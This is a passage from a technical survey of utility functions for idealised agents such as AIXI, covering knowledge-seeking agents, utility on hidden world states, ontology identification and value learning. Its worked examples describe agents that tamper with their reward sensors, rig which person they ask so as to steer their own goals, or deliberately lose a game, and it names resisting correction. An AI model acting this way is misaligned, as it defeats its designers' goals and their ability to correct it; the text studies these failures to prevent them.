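The expected information gain equals the expected surprise minus the surprise expected under each hypothesis, averaged over the hypotheses. The subtracted term is zero when all the hypotheses are deterministic, so the two scores then coincide, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes. This is why the last two columns agree for the test. If A and B are equally likely and a noisy test gives the right answer nine times out of ten, the result carries 1 bit of surprise, of which 0.47 bits are noise. The agent expects to gain the other 0.53 bits, so it would still rather run the test than watch the coin.

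Orseau and colleagues prove that KL-KSA learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take, a guarantee that AIXI lacks. KL-KSA has no interest in reward or survival, but it avoids inescapable traps because an agent stuck in one has little left to learn. The paper's toy experiments agree with the theory.

The knowledge-seeking agents also do better than AIXI on a stricter criterion. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), the entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents are both strongly asymptotically optimal if the environment is deterministic and computable. This means that the value of the agent's behaviour, by its own measure, approaches the best possible value in the true environment. The paper explains that these agents can explore all the time because they need not balance exploring against collecting rewards.

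The entropy-seeking agent can still fail without any noise if the percept probabilities under its hypotheses add up to less than 1. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. A test returns a different percept under each hypothesis, but only one time in ten, and otherwise the interaction ends. Waiting returns the same percept under both hypotheses, but only half the time. Each test result has probability 0.05, so the test's expected surprise is 2 × 0.05 × log₂ 20 ≈ 0.43 bits. Waiting scores 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits, so the agent waits, although it cannot learn anything that way. The percept from waiting counts as surprising only because half the probability is missing. If we rescale the percept probabilities to add up to 1, the test scores 1 bit and waiting scores 0.

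The agent can compute all of these scores from its own beliefs, so no outside supervisor needs to supply them. But the scores reflect none of the designer's goals except exploration, so an experiment that destroys something valuable scores as high as a harmless one that is equally informative.

### Histories that never end or break off

A finite lifetime is convenient because every history then has a last step at which to score it. Without one, an agent has to take an expectation over infinite histories, and with AIXI's beliefs it must also consider histories that break off. Wyeth and Hutter define a utility-based AIXI for this case. Its utility function u assigns a nonnegative score to every history, finite or infinite. The value of a policy π is

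V(π) = Σ P(h) · u(h) + ∫ u(ω) dP(ω)

The sum runs over finite histories h and the integral over infinite histories ω. P(h) is the probability that the interaction stops exactly at h, which equals the semimeasure loss at h when the agent follows π. Wyeth and Hutter show that interpreting the loss this way determines P uniquely. The agent adopts a policy with the highest value under the universal mixture. Wyeth and Hutter require u to be continuous, which guarantees that such a policy exists.

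The defective coin program described earlier is a simple example without actions. Half the time it never writes anything, and otherwise it copies out coin flips forever. Suppose the empty sequence has utility 0.2, and every other sequence has utility 1 if it begins with a 1 and 0 if it begins with a 0. The expected utility is then 1/2 × 0.2 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.35. Someone has to choose the 0.2, because a general utility function has no default score for a history that breaks off. With rewards, the total collected so far is an obvious score. Wyeth and Hutter's alternative, which uses the Choquet integral, scores such a history by its worst continuation.

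Wyeth and Hutter write that they "seem to be the first" to rigorously formulate a general class of utility functions for agents that learn from histories, and to define best policies by expected utility. This claim is too strong for lifetimes of fixed length. Hay had already derived the planning rule for any utility function on effects, and with finitely many histories the expectation is well defined and a best policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter cite Mennen and Orseau but not Hay, Dewey or Heinisch. Their paper adds a treatment of infinite and interrupted histories, and results on how well a program can approximate the value.

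Wyeth and Hutter also say that their work subsumes Orseau's agents. This holds if Orseau's agent fixes the weights of all future steps once, as with a fixed lifetime. With a moving horizon, it in effect maximises a different utility function at every step, whereas Wyeth and Hutter's agent has only one.

This conference paper gives only proof ideas for its main new theorems, and full proofs are not yet in print. For the existence of a best policy, it refers to the compactness of the space of histories and to a similar argument by Lattimore and Hutter. The methods are standard, so there is no particular reason to doubt the results. The authors call their analysis exploratory and "not very deep", and Wyeth has advised most readers to wait for a more complete journal version.

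### Does the agent care only about its inputs?

Mennen objects that AIXI can optimise only the input it receives, not the parts of the world it cannot observe. Given the chance, it would tamper with its input channel to see good things instead of making them happen. He thinks Heinisch's change does not solve the problem, because her utility function still depends only on the agent's inputs and actions.

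Suppose a robot has to keep a flower bed moist and observes it through a moisture sensor. It can water the bed, which works 90 percent of the time, or put the sensor in a glass of water. In the glass, the sensor always reads "wet", but the bed is moist only if it rains, which has a 20 percent chance. If the utility function u counts wet readings, watering has an expected utility of 0.9 and using the glass has an expected utility of 1, so the robot uses the glass.

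A defender of history-based utility can answer that this u is badly chosen. The history also records what the robot did, so u can score a wet reading after watering differently from a wet reading in a glass. Following Hay's formula, let u(h) be the probability that the bed is moist, given h. Watering then scores 0.9 and the glass 0.2, so the robot waters the bed. An agent with this u makes the same choices as one whose utility function refers to the bed itself, because its actions can depend only on its history. In this sense, defining utility on histories does not restrict what the agent can pursue.

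Mennen's objection still applies to the designer's task. She must supply the probability that the bed is moist for every history, including those in which the robot tampers with the sensor in ways she never thought of. If she sets the probability too high for one of these histories, the robot will find that way of tampering. Experience cannot correct her mistake, since the robot observes the bed only through the sensor. AIXI's mixture does not supply the missing probabilities either, because it predicts percepts, and nothing in its programs marks which part of the computation is the flower bed.

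## Utility defined on the world behind the observations

Several researchers have tried to make the agent care about the flower bed itself by applying the utility function to the agent's hypotheses about the world instead of to its history. If the function can identify the bed in each hypothesis, the designer no longer has to specify the probability that the bed is moist, because it follows from the agent's beliefs.

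### From a sum of rewards to a sum over programs

In 2012 Mennen showed how little AIXI's planning rule has to change. He starts from another way of writing the universal mixture, which agrees with the earlier one up to a constant factor. Take a deterministic program q that reads the agent's actions and writes percepts. Random events become extra bits in the program's text, so an environment with one coin toss turns into two programs, one for heads and one for tails. Each program has the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The probability of a history is the total weight of the programs that reproduce it:

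ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all q with q(a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ

Suppose the agent has a fixed lifetime of m steps. AIXI multiplies the probability of each complete history by its total reward, so the history contributes

(r₁ + … + rₘ) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

All the programs in this sum produce the same percepts, and therefore the same rewards. The total reward can move inside the sum:

Σ (r₁ + … + rₘ) · 2^(−ℓ(q))

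Now every program has a term of its own. Mennen replaces the total reward in that term with a utility that may differ from one program to the next:

Σ U(q, a₁…aₘ) · 2^(−ℓ(q))

U does not need the percepts as a separate input, because a deterministic program and a sequence of actions together fix everything that happens. Mennen assumes that U is bounded, since the sum runs over infinitely many programs and might otherwise diverge. The agent plans as before, alternating between maxima over actions and sums over percepts.

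For the flower bed, U would run each program on the robot's actions, find the soil and check whether it is moist. A program in which the sensor sits in its glass and reads "wet" while the bed dries out scores 0. Mennen concluded that his agent has no reason to deceive its own senses. Heinisch replied that someone must still specify which programs and actions involve such deception, which she considered the same problem in different words.

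In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Bill Hibbard describes an agent that first infers a model of the environment from its history and then computes utility from the model, including internal states that the agent never observes. The designer doesn't know in advance which variables the learned model will contain, so she writes specifications that the agent matches to structures in the model. For the flower bed, she might specify a quantity that rises with rain and watering and falls in the sun.

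Hibbard admits that such specifications are prior assumptions about the environment, so his approach will not work in arbitrary environments. He expects it to work for agents designed to act in the physical world. This limits its use for AIXI, whose hypotheses include every computable environment. In many of these environments, nothing matches the specification for soil, or several things do, but the utility function must still return a score.

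### The score of a history is an average

Mennen's agent seems to care about something other than its history, but for a finite lifetime a utility function on histories produces exactly the same choices. Let w(q | h) be the updated weight of program q after the complete history h, which is 2^(−ℓ(q)) divided by ξ(h). Define

ū(h) = Σ w(q | h) · U(q, a₁…aₘ)

with the sum running over the programs that reproduce h. Multiplying ū(h) by ξ(h) cancels the division and returns Mennen's expression. His rule is therefore the earlier rule for history-based utility, with ū as the utility function. Heinisch made this observation in her reply, although her formula left out the weights and Mennen had to put them back. Hay's formula from 2005 has the same form, with effects in the place of programs.

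Because ū averages over programs, it depends on the agent's prior beliefs. For example, two programs might both show the agent a sparkling stone in a case and respond identically to everything it does. The first is 10 bits long and contains a diamond, so U assigns it 1. The second is 12 bits long and contains only an image of a diamond, so U assigns it 0. Their prior weights, 2^(−10) and 2^(−12), are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the agent assigns probability 0.8 to the diamond being real. Every new percept is equally probable under both programs, so updating by Bayes' rule does not change the ratio. The value of ū is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 for every history.

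The 0.8 comes from the choice of reference computer. On a computer with a built-in instruction for drawing images, the second program might take only 8 bits. The probabilities are then 0.2 and 0.8, and every history scores 0.2. An agent that can either guard the stone or abandon it for other work worth 0.5 in both worlds therefore guards it if the first computer is the reference and abandons it if the second is.

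AIXI's choices always depend to some extent on the reference computer. When two reference computers lead to different predictions about what the agent will see, experience can correct the predictions for the actions the agent takes, but no experience bears on the disagreement about the diamond. Using only the most probable model, as one might in Hibbard's scheme, does not help either, because the score is then 1 with the first computer and 0 with the second.

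This is arguably not a flaw in U as an objective, since a person with no way to tell a diamond from its image would also have to go by which story was more plausible. U has an advantage when a test does exist. Suppose the agent can scratch the stone, and the result would show which program is right. Guarding the stone untested is worth 0.8, while testing first and then choosing is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The agent will therefore give up to 0.1 to run the test, whereas an agent whose utility depends only on how the stone looks would give up nothing.

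### Does the average stay continuous?

Wyeth and Hutter claim, without proof, that their framework subsumes Mennen's proposal, Orseau's agents and another 2012 paper by Hibbard, *Avoiding unintended AI behaviors*. The claim is correct for Mennen's agent with a finite lifetime if the utility function may depend on the agent's prior, because the average ū then depends only on the first m steps, and any such function is continuous.

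Infinite lifetimes are harder. Mennen lets U depend on a program and an infinite sequence of actions, and he requires U to be continuous in the actions. This means that if action sequences agree with a given sequence for longer and longer, their utilities under the same program must approach its utility. He proves that a best policy exists under this condition and shows with an example that there may be none without it. Wyeth and Hutter instead require continuity in the whole history, including percepts.

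Mennen's condition does not guarantee Wyeth and Hutter's. For example, one program might show a blank screen forever and contain a diamond, while for every n another program shows a blank screen for n steps, then a white one forever, and contains no diamond. The agent's actions make no difference, so Mennen's condition holds trivially. If we ignore all other programs, the history that stays blank forever scores 1, and any history that turns white after n steps scores 0. As n grows, the histories that turn white agree with the blank one for longer, but their scores stay at 0. The average is therefore discontinuous at the blank history, so Wyeth and Hutter's definition excludes it.

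A best policy can exist for Mennen's agent even where the history utility is discontinuous, as it is here. His proof relies on the fact that all but finitely many of the programs have a total weight as small as we like, so they can hardly affect the expected utility. For the remaining programs, it is enough that utility is continuous in the actions.

So Wyeth and Hutter's claim does not fully hold, at least if subsuming a proposal means allowing its utility function. It does hold in a weaker sense, because for any given policy, a discounted form of Dewey's construction gives a continuous utility function under which that policy is optimal.

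Mennen's infinite version also has a gap. Each program in his sum has finite length, but an endless series of coin tosses needs infinitely many random bits. Most outcomes of such a series have no program that produces them, so for those outcomes ū is zero divided by zero.

The division also matters for computation. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a program can approximate the value of a policy from below if it can approximate both the utility function and the probabilities from below. Their theorem does not cover ū in general, because dividing by an approximated probability can produce a function that no program can approximate from below. Mennen's expression avoids the division. If U is nonnegative and a program can approximate it from below, the program can run all candidate environments in parallel and, each time one finishes reproducing a history, add that candidate's weighted utility to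 the history's total.

### Finding a diamond in a program

So far U has been taken for granted. Writing it down is the hard part, even for a goal as simple as making diamonds.

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) poses this as an open problem, asking for a formula for an agent that would create as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. He chose diamond because it has a clear physical definition. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. In the entry's simplified version, the agent has unlimited computing power, runs on a processor separate from the world it acts on, and meets no other agents like itself.

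Mennen's formula would solve the simplified problem if someone supplied U, but U has to recognise diamond in every program that perfectly predicts the agent's percepts. Diamond is defined in terms of carbon atoms, and such a program need not represent any. It may instead track a quantum state, or something physicists have not yet discovered, and it may store this in any format.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied a related difficulty. An ontology, in his sense, is the agent's model of its environment, with the states and objects the model contains. An agent has an ontological crisis when it replaces its model and its utility function no longer applies to the new one. He describes an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, a goal its programmers expressed through the movement of atoms.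 If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not refer to atoms at all.

De Blanc notes that AIXI avoids such crises because the possible percept sequences stay the same when the model changes. But like Hay, he rejects reward because it is only a proxy for what builders care about.

He proposes a method for models with finitely many hidden states. Let φ assign to each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The new utility of a state s is then the old utility averaged over that distribution:

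U_new(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) · U_old(s′)

To find φ, de Blanc introduces a second map ψ in the opposite direction and adjusts both until either model can be used in place of the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating that result back should give nearly the same prediction as the new model. The same should hold with the models exchanged, and both models should give matching predictions of the agent's sensor readings. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and minimises the total.

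He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points, and it found several local optima. In the best result, φ maps the cells as follows:

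| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about 1/2 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right end of the new corridor therefore has utility 1 and every other cell has utility 0, as one would hope. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the new corridor's fourth cell would have utility 1 and its middle cell about 0.5.

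De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it is not computationally tractable for large models. It also does not cover continuous models or models with time steps of different lengths. AIXI presents two further obstacles. Its programs may use unlimited memory, so they need not have finitely many states. AIXI also considers every model from the start, so it never replaces one with another. De Blanc does suggest translating a utility function from one hand-made model to a family of others before turning the agent on, but for AIXI that family would have to include every program.

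De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states, so models with exactly the same structure must map onto each other exactly. This also creates a problem of principle. If the states of the diamond program and the image program correspond one to one and behave alike, an agent that switches from the first to the second will transfer the full utility of the diamond to the image.

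In a footnote to *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth points out a different problem. Even an excellent model of the world may "lazily evaluate" whatever AIXI does not perceive, computing it only when a percept depends on it, which saves random bits. He sees such a program as a leaner version of an approximately correct model, not as a belief that nothing exists unobserved. But anyone who searches the program for people or diamonds may not find them where they expect.

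This can distort the agent's choices. For example, a coin toss might decide whether a sealed box contains a diamond. An eager program reads the toss when the box closes, so it splits into two programs, one with the diamond and one without. A lazy program reads the toss only if the agent opens the box. While the box is closed, the lazy program has probability 1/2 and the two eager ones have 1/4 each, if the programs are otherwise equally long.

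Wyeth remarks that lazy evaluation should not matter once we take all models in aggregate. This is true of predictions, since both kinds of program give an even chance of finding a diamond, but not of a utility function U that counts only the diamonds a program has computed. With such a U, leaving the box closed has an expected utility of 1/4, while opening it has an expected utility of 1/2, because the lazy program must then read the toss as well. The agent would therefore still care about what it sees, and would give something up to open boxes even though this creates no diamonds.

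### Rewards that an experiment could reveal

U could avoid this distortion by depending on what the agent would have found if it had opened the box. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) develops a theory along these lines. Its agent does not perceive its reward but can estimate it at any moment by an experiment, which may be costly. Kosoy gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica, donates money to fight malaria in Africa, and may never see the person she saves.

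Kosoy first considers replacing the hidden reward with its average under the agent's beliefs, as in the derivation of ū above. This preserves the expected utility of every policy but not its regret, which is the gap between the reward the agent gets and the reward it would get if it knew the true environment from the beginning. Researchers use regret to measure how well an agent learns, so the replacement can conceal a failure to learn.

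Her example has two actions, two equally likely hypotheses and a single observation that never changes. Under one hypothesis, the first action always leads to a state with reward 1 and the second to a state with reward 0. The other hypothesis swaps these rewards. The starting state has reward 1/2. With a discount of 0.9 per step, an agent that knows the true hypothesis collects 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. An agent that doesn't know it expects 5 whatever it does, and can never improve because its observations tell it nothing. Its regret is 4.5. If we substitute the averaged reward, which is always 1/2, the informed agent also collects 5 and the calculated regret is zero.

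Learning fails here because the model assigns different rewards to states that no experiment can tell apart. Kosoy compares this to Alice caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence has no observable effect. Kosoy therefore assigns rewards to "instrumental states", which specify how likely each response from the environment is under every possible course of action from now on. Two situations with the same probabilities are the same instrumental state, even if a program represents them differently.

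The reward must be a continuous, affine function R of the instrumental state. Affine means that the reward of a probabilistic mixture of states is the weighted average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that every such function corresponds to an experiment, meaning a procedure that is certain to end and whose outcome is scored. If R lies between 0 and 1, there is an experiment with scores between −2 and 2 whose expected score equals R for the state in which it began. Conversely, every experiment with bounded scores defines a continuous, affine reward.

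An agent may damage what it values by observing it. Kosoy imagines a machine whose goal is to have paperclips inside a closed box, where it shapes scrap metal by pulling levers. It can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the tools move chaotically and ruins the metal. The machine therefore has to look now and then to learn what the levers do, but keep the shutter closed most of the time to make paperclips.

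Applied to AIXI, this definition removes the kind of dependence on the prior that the diamond example revealed. Write R(ν | h) for the reward of the instrumental state that environment ν is in after the history h, and treat the end of an interaction as one more percept so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Because R is affine,

Σν w(ν | h) · R(ν | h) = R(ξ | h)

The average over hypotheses equals the reward of the mixture's own predictions, so it no longer depends on how the prior divides its weight among programs that make the same predictions. Lazy and eager programs for the sealed box also receive the same reward on average, because opening the box would reveal a diamond equally often.

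In exchange, the designer loses the ability to prefer a diamond to a perfect image of one. A perfect image would have to scratch glass, conduct heat and burn like a diamond in every experiment the agent could ever perform, so she can still prefer a diamond to an ordinary image. The loss is greater when she cares about facts the agent can never observe. In Kosoy's example, a robot bodyguard can save a person only by stopping the bullets with its body. If the robot receives the same blank observation forever after its destruction, all the worlds after its destruction are a single instrumental state, so they have the same reward whether or not the person survived.

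Kosoy also proves a regret bound, which shows that the agent's average loss per step shrinks roughly like the cube root of 1 − γ as the agent becomes more patient and its discount γ approaches 1. The theorem covers agents that observe the state of the environment but do not know how it affects their reward. For example, a robot that has to sort balls by weight may see which are gold and which are silver without knowing which metal is heavier. The theorem assumes finitely many states, experiments of limited expected length and no irreversible mistakes. It does not apply to AIXI, whose hypotheses include environments in which a single wrong action does irreversible damage.

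Researchers in reinforcement learning who do not start from universal agents also question the assumption that an agent can always observe its rewards, as Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) do in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*.

A reward on instrumental states applies to every program automatically, so the agent never has to translate it from one model to another, as de Blanc's agent does. The designer must still choose an experiment that the robot cannot rig in advance. If she chooses "read the moisture sensor", the robot can earn the full reward by putting the sensor in a glass of water. Kosoy suggests starting from a reward function on one familiar model and extending it to all instrumental states by Occam's razor, using the shortest program that describes a suitable experiment and how to score it. She leaves this for future research and does not know whether de Blanc's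 maps would produce the kind of reward function she requires.

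## Learning the utility function instead of fixing it

A designer who cannot write down what she wants may still know what would count as evidence of it, such as her answer to a question. Dewey's *Learning What to Value* builds on this idea. Besides the observation-utility maximiser described earlier, Dewey proposed the value learner, an agent that is uncertain about its utility function and treats its history as evidence about it. The designer supplies a pool of candidate utility functions U and, for each complete history h, the probability P(U | h) that U is the right one. The value of a policy π is then

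V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

where P(h | π) is the probability, under the agent's beliefs, that π leads to h. Hay's formula has the same shape, but he averaged over unknown facts and Dewey averages over unknown values.

An online discussion, *value learners and wireheading*, describes this as an agent with a mutable value system, which is misleading in one respect. The agent's beliefs about which candidate utility function is right change, but the inner sum is a single fixed function of the history, so the agent's plans stay consistent over time.

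### A question worth its price

Suppose a gardening robot has one bed to plant. Its owner, Anna, wants either beans or roses, and the robot considers both equally likely. The candidate utility function U_B assigns 1 to a bed of beans and 0 to roses. Roses grow poorly in this soil, so the candidate U_R assigns only 0.4 to a bed of roses, and 0 to beans. The robot can ask Anna, who answers truthfully, but interrupting her reduces the utility by 0.1 under either candidate.

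Without asking, the robot expects 0.5 from beans and 0.2 from roses, so it would plant beans. If it asks, it gets 0.9 half the time and 0.3 half the time, an average of 0.6. It therefore asks, and would do so even if asking reduced its payoff by up to 0.1. Standard decision theory calculates the value of information about facts in this way but takes the agent's values as given. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a value-of-information theorem for agents that refine their values.

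The calculation scores each harvest by what the robot will believe after Anna's answer. Armstrong (*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, 2015) warns against using the robot's present beliefs instead. Under those beliefs, beans planted after the answer "beans" would score only 0.5, and roses planted after "roses" only 0.2. Asking would be worth 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25, so the robot would plant beans without asking. Armstrong calls this the naive Cake or Death problem, after an agent unsure whether baking cakes or killing people is right.

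### Steering the answer

Even an agent that uses its later beliefs can have a reason not to ask a question. Suppose the robot has overheard that Anna wants roses, but the designer's rule counts only direct answers and leaves both candidates at 1/2 until the robot asks. Planting beans without asking still scores 0.5. If the robot asked, Anna would certainly answer "roses", and the score would be 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The robot therefore plants beans without asking, although it knows what Anna would say.

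Armstrong's remedy comes from probability theory. A Bayesian cannot expect new evidence to move her probability in a particular direction, because she would then have reason to move it already. Armstrong demands the same of values. For every action a and every candidate U,

E[ P(U) after a ] = P(U) now

He calls this conservation of expected ethics. The robot that has overheard Anna violates it because asking is certain to raise the probability of U_R from 1/2 to 1. Before it overheard her, asking would have moved that probability to 0 or 1 with equal chance. That would have kept the average at 1/2, so the condition allows the robot to learn in that case.

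Armstrong then shows that the condition is too weak. In his example, an agent can make cakes or deaths. It can make three of whichever is easier or one of the other, and it will find out which is easier before it acts. It also expects that if it asks which is right, it will be told the harder one. Cake and death are symmetric here, so the expected probability that each is right stays at 1/2. But the agent's expected score is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 if it does not ask and 1 if it does. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold conditional on every fact as well, including the fact that cakes are easier. He concedes that nobody knows how to design such an agent in general and that the requirement may be too strong to be useful.

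His alternative is to compensate the agent for a change of values. Suppose the robot maximises U_B and expects a score of 1, and Anna switches it to U_R, under which it expects 0.4. Its objective becomes U_R − 0.4 + 1, so it expects 1 either way and has no reason to prevent or cause the switch. But the robot plans as if no switch will come. If beans would do better planted next week, it waits, even if it knows that Anna will switch it to roses tomorrow. The plan that is best for such an agent now may therefore not be best for it later. Armstrong also accepts that it would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now.

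### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turn these ideas into two properties of a learning process, by which they mean the rule P(U | h). A process is unriggable if the average utility function the agent expects to end up with,

Σₕ P(h | π) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U

is the same for every policy π, from every point in the agent's life onwards. This is an average of functions, for example ½U_B + ½U_R. A process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone settles how probable each candidate is, and the agent learns about the candidates only by learning which environment it is in:

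P(U | h) = Σν w(ν | h) · P(U | ν)

where w(ν | h) is the updated weight of the environment ν. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because no policy can change the expected result of updating these weights.

Whether a process has these properties depends on the agent's beliefs. Suppose Anna shares the garden with Ben, and the robot goes by whichever of them answers first. If the robot is sure that they agree, the process is uninfluenceable, since their common wish is a fact about the environment.

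If their wishes are independent, the process is still unriggable, because each of them is equally likely to say "beans" or "roses". But it is influenceable, because in an environment where Anna would say "beans" and Ben "roses", the robot's choice of whom to ask determines what it comes to believe. No fixed value of P(U_B | ν) fits both answers, since Anna's requires 1 and Ben's requires 0.

If the robot knows that Anna will say "beans" and Ben "roses", the process is riggable. Asking Anna scores 0.9, asking Ben 0.3 and asking nobody 0.5, so the robot asks Anna. But planting beans at once would be better under both candidates, giving 1 under U_B and 0 under U_R, while asking Anna first gives 0.9 and −0.1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to be worse than another under every candidate. They also prove that for any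 riggable process, one can relabel the candidates so that the agent chooses such a policy.

Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent should want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse this rule so that it will want the other side to win. Either way, it has an even chance of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the rule because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

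Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process leads to the same behaviour as some uninfluenceable one, provided the set of environments is rich enough. But the equivalent process may need strange candidate utility functions. When Anna's and Ben's wishes are independent, it assigns the function 1.5·U_B − 0.5·U_R to the environment where both would say "beans". This function penalises roses, which neither original candidate does.

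### Asking what the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues repair a learning process that the agent can influence by making it depend on what would have happened under a fixed default policy. They compare three instructions about an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago cannot influence its goal. An agent told to maximise the reward function that will be in the envelope in an hour can write its own goal. An agent told to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope if the agent had never been switched on can still write a message there, but it learns nothing about its goal from that message.

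Suppose the robot's default policy is to ask Anna. The right utility function is then the one she would name if asked. If the robot knows she would say "beans", it plants beans at once and scores 1. If it has overheard that she wants roses, it plants roses and scores 0.4. If it does not know what she wants, it asks her, and it treats Ben's answer as evidence only if his wishes are connected with hers.

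Armstrong and colleagues tested the repair in a small grid world, with agents trained by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. A child must learn from a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Money gives a banker a reward of 10, a stethoscope gives a doctor a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.1. The father stands closer to the child than the mother does. The standard agent believes the first parent it asks, and considers both careers equally likely if it asks neither. The counterfactual agent relies on what the mother would say.

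| What the agent knows about the parents | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Its true reward | Reward of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Their answers are independent | asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
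| They agree | asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The true rewards are defined so that the mother's answer is correct, and the third row partly reflects that choice. The first row does not depend on it, because the detour to the mother lowers the agent's reward by 0.4 under both reward functions.

This repair requires the designer to settle a great deal in advance, because Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. She must also define "asking" and "parent".

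For AIXI, an uninfluenceable process amounts to a utility function on the world, because each environment has its own average of the candidates. The designer would have to find Anna's wishes in every program, just as she had to find diamonds in the earlier example. The counterfactual version is easier to state, because she can run each program on the default actions and read the answer from the percepts. But AIXI then has to predict what would have happened under a policy it may never follow, and its convergence guarantee does not cover such predictions.

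### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, combine value learning with an ordinary reward signal. A human judge looks at the state s of the world and issues that state's true utility as a reward. The agent sees only the reward r that its sensor displays, which may differ from the judge's reward if the agent has tampered with the sensor. It uses r as evidence about the judge's utility function.

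On its own, this still leaves the agent maximising expected reward. After seeing reward r in state s, the agent rules out every candidate utility function that does not assign r to s. The remaining candidates all assign r to s, so the expected utility of s is r.

A constraint on the agent's actions makes the difference. Let B(r | s) be the probability that the sensor displays r in state s, according to the agent's model of the world. Let C(U) be its prior over candidates, and C(r | s) the total prior of the candidates that assign r to s. The agent may take an action only if, for every state s it might lead to and every reward r,

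B(r | s) = C(r | s)

Under this constraint, the displayed reward cannot be expected to shift the agent's beliefs about the candidates, which is Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics. The value of an action a reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(U) · U(s)

with the sum running over states and candidates. The displayed reward no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with it.

Suppose a chess program has two candidate utility functions. The first has prior probability 2/3 and assigns a loss −1, and the second has prior probability 1/3 and assigns a loss +1. Both assign a neutral position 0. Without the constraint, the program would lose on purpose and fix its sensor at 1. The reading would then count as proof of the second candidate, so the program would value the loss at 1. The constraint forbids this because the rigged sensor shows 1 with certainty, while the candidates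 give that reward a probability of only 1/3. With an unaltered sensor, losing is worth −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral position.

The constraint does not exclude all tampering. If the two candidates were equally likely, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would satisfy it and lead the program to the wrong conclusion. Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent tampers only deliberately, and the program has no incentive to tamper. In their simulation with ten candidates, a reward-maximising agent always chose a sensor that reported only the maximum reward, while under most settings the constrained agent could choose only honest sensors.

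The result also requires that at least one action satisfy the constraint and that B and C agree whenever the sensor is honest. To make them agree, the designer can observe the agent's predictions in a few states where she is sure the sensor is honest, and solve for C(U). Two such states were enough in the simulation, but the method needs a finite pool of candidate utility functions. The candidates must also not depend on the state of the sensor. A candidate that equals the displayed reward fits every possible display, so no evidence can refute it, and maximising it encourages tampering. The theorem covers only a single action followed by a single reward. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether it extends to many steps and whether Solomonoff-style priors for B and C would agree, so the result does not yet apply to AIXI.

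### What the designer still writes by hand

A designer who uses learning must still specify three things: the pool of utility functions, the prior and the link from evidence to values. The pool must contain a suitable function, and its members need a common scale. If we multiply U_R by 5, a bed of roses scores 2, and a robot that cannot ask questions will plant roses instead of beans, even though nothing about Anna has changed. Bowling and colleagues' axioms do not provide a common scale, because they leave the scale and zero point of each utility function undetermined.

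The prior matters most when the evidence can't distinguish between hypotheses. "Grow what Anna wants" and "make Anna say she is pleased" may predict the same answers from her in every situation the robot has met. Their relative probability then stays where the prior set it, as with the diamond and its image.

The link has to cover values that people never show, because people care about much more than they can demonstrate through their actions. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem. He argues that human values have a rational structure, so a system can infer some of them from others. For example, someone who wants roses because her mother grew them probably also wants to keep her mother's letters. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* discusses open problems in learning values from labelled examples.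 Everitt and Hutter name three problems from Soares's paper that their own agent might not avoid: resisting correction, drawing unforeseen conclusions from its evidence, and failing to identify the things its values refer to.

### Will capable systems learn their goals anyway?

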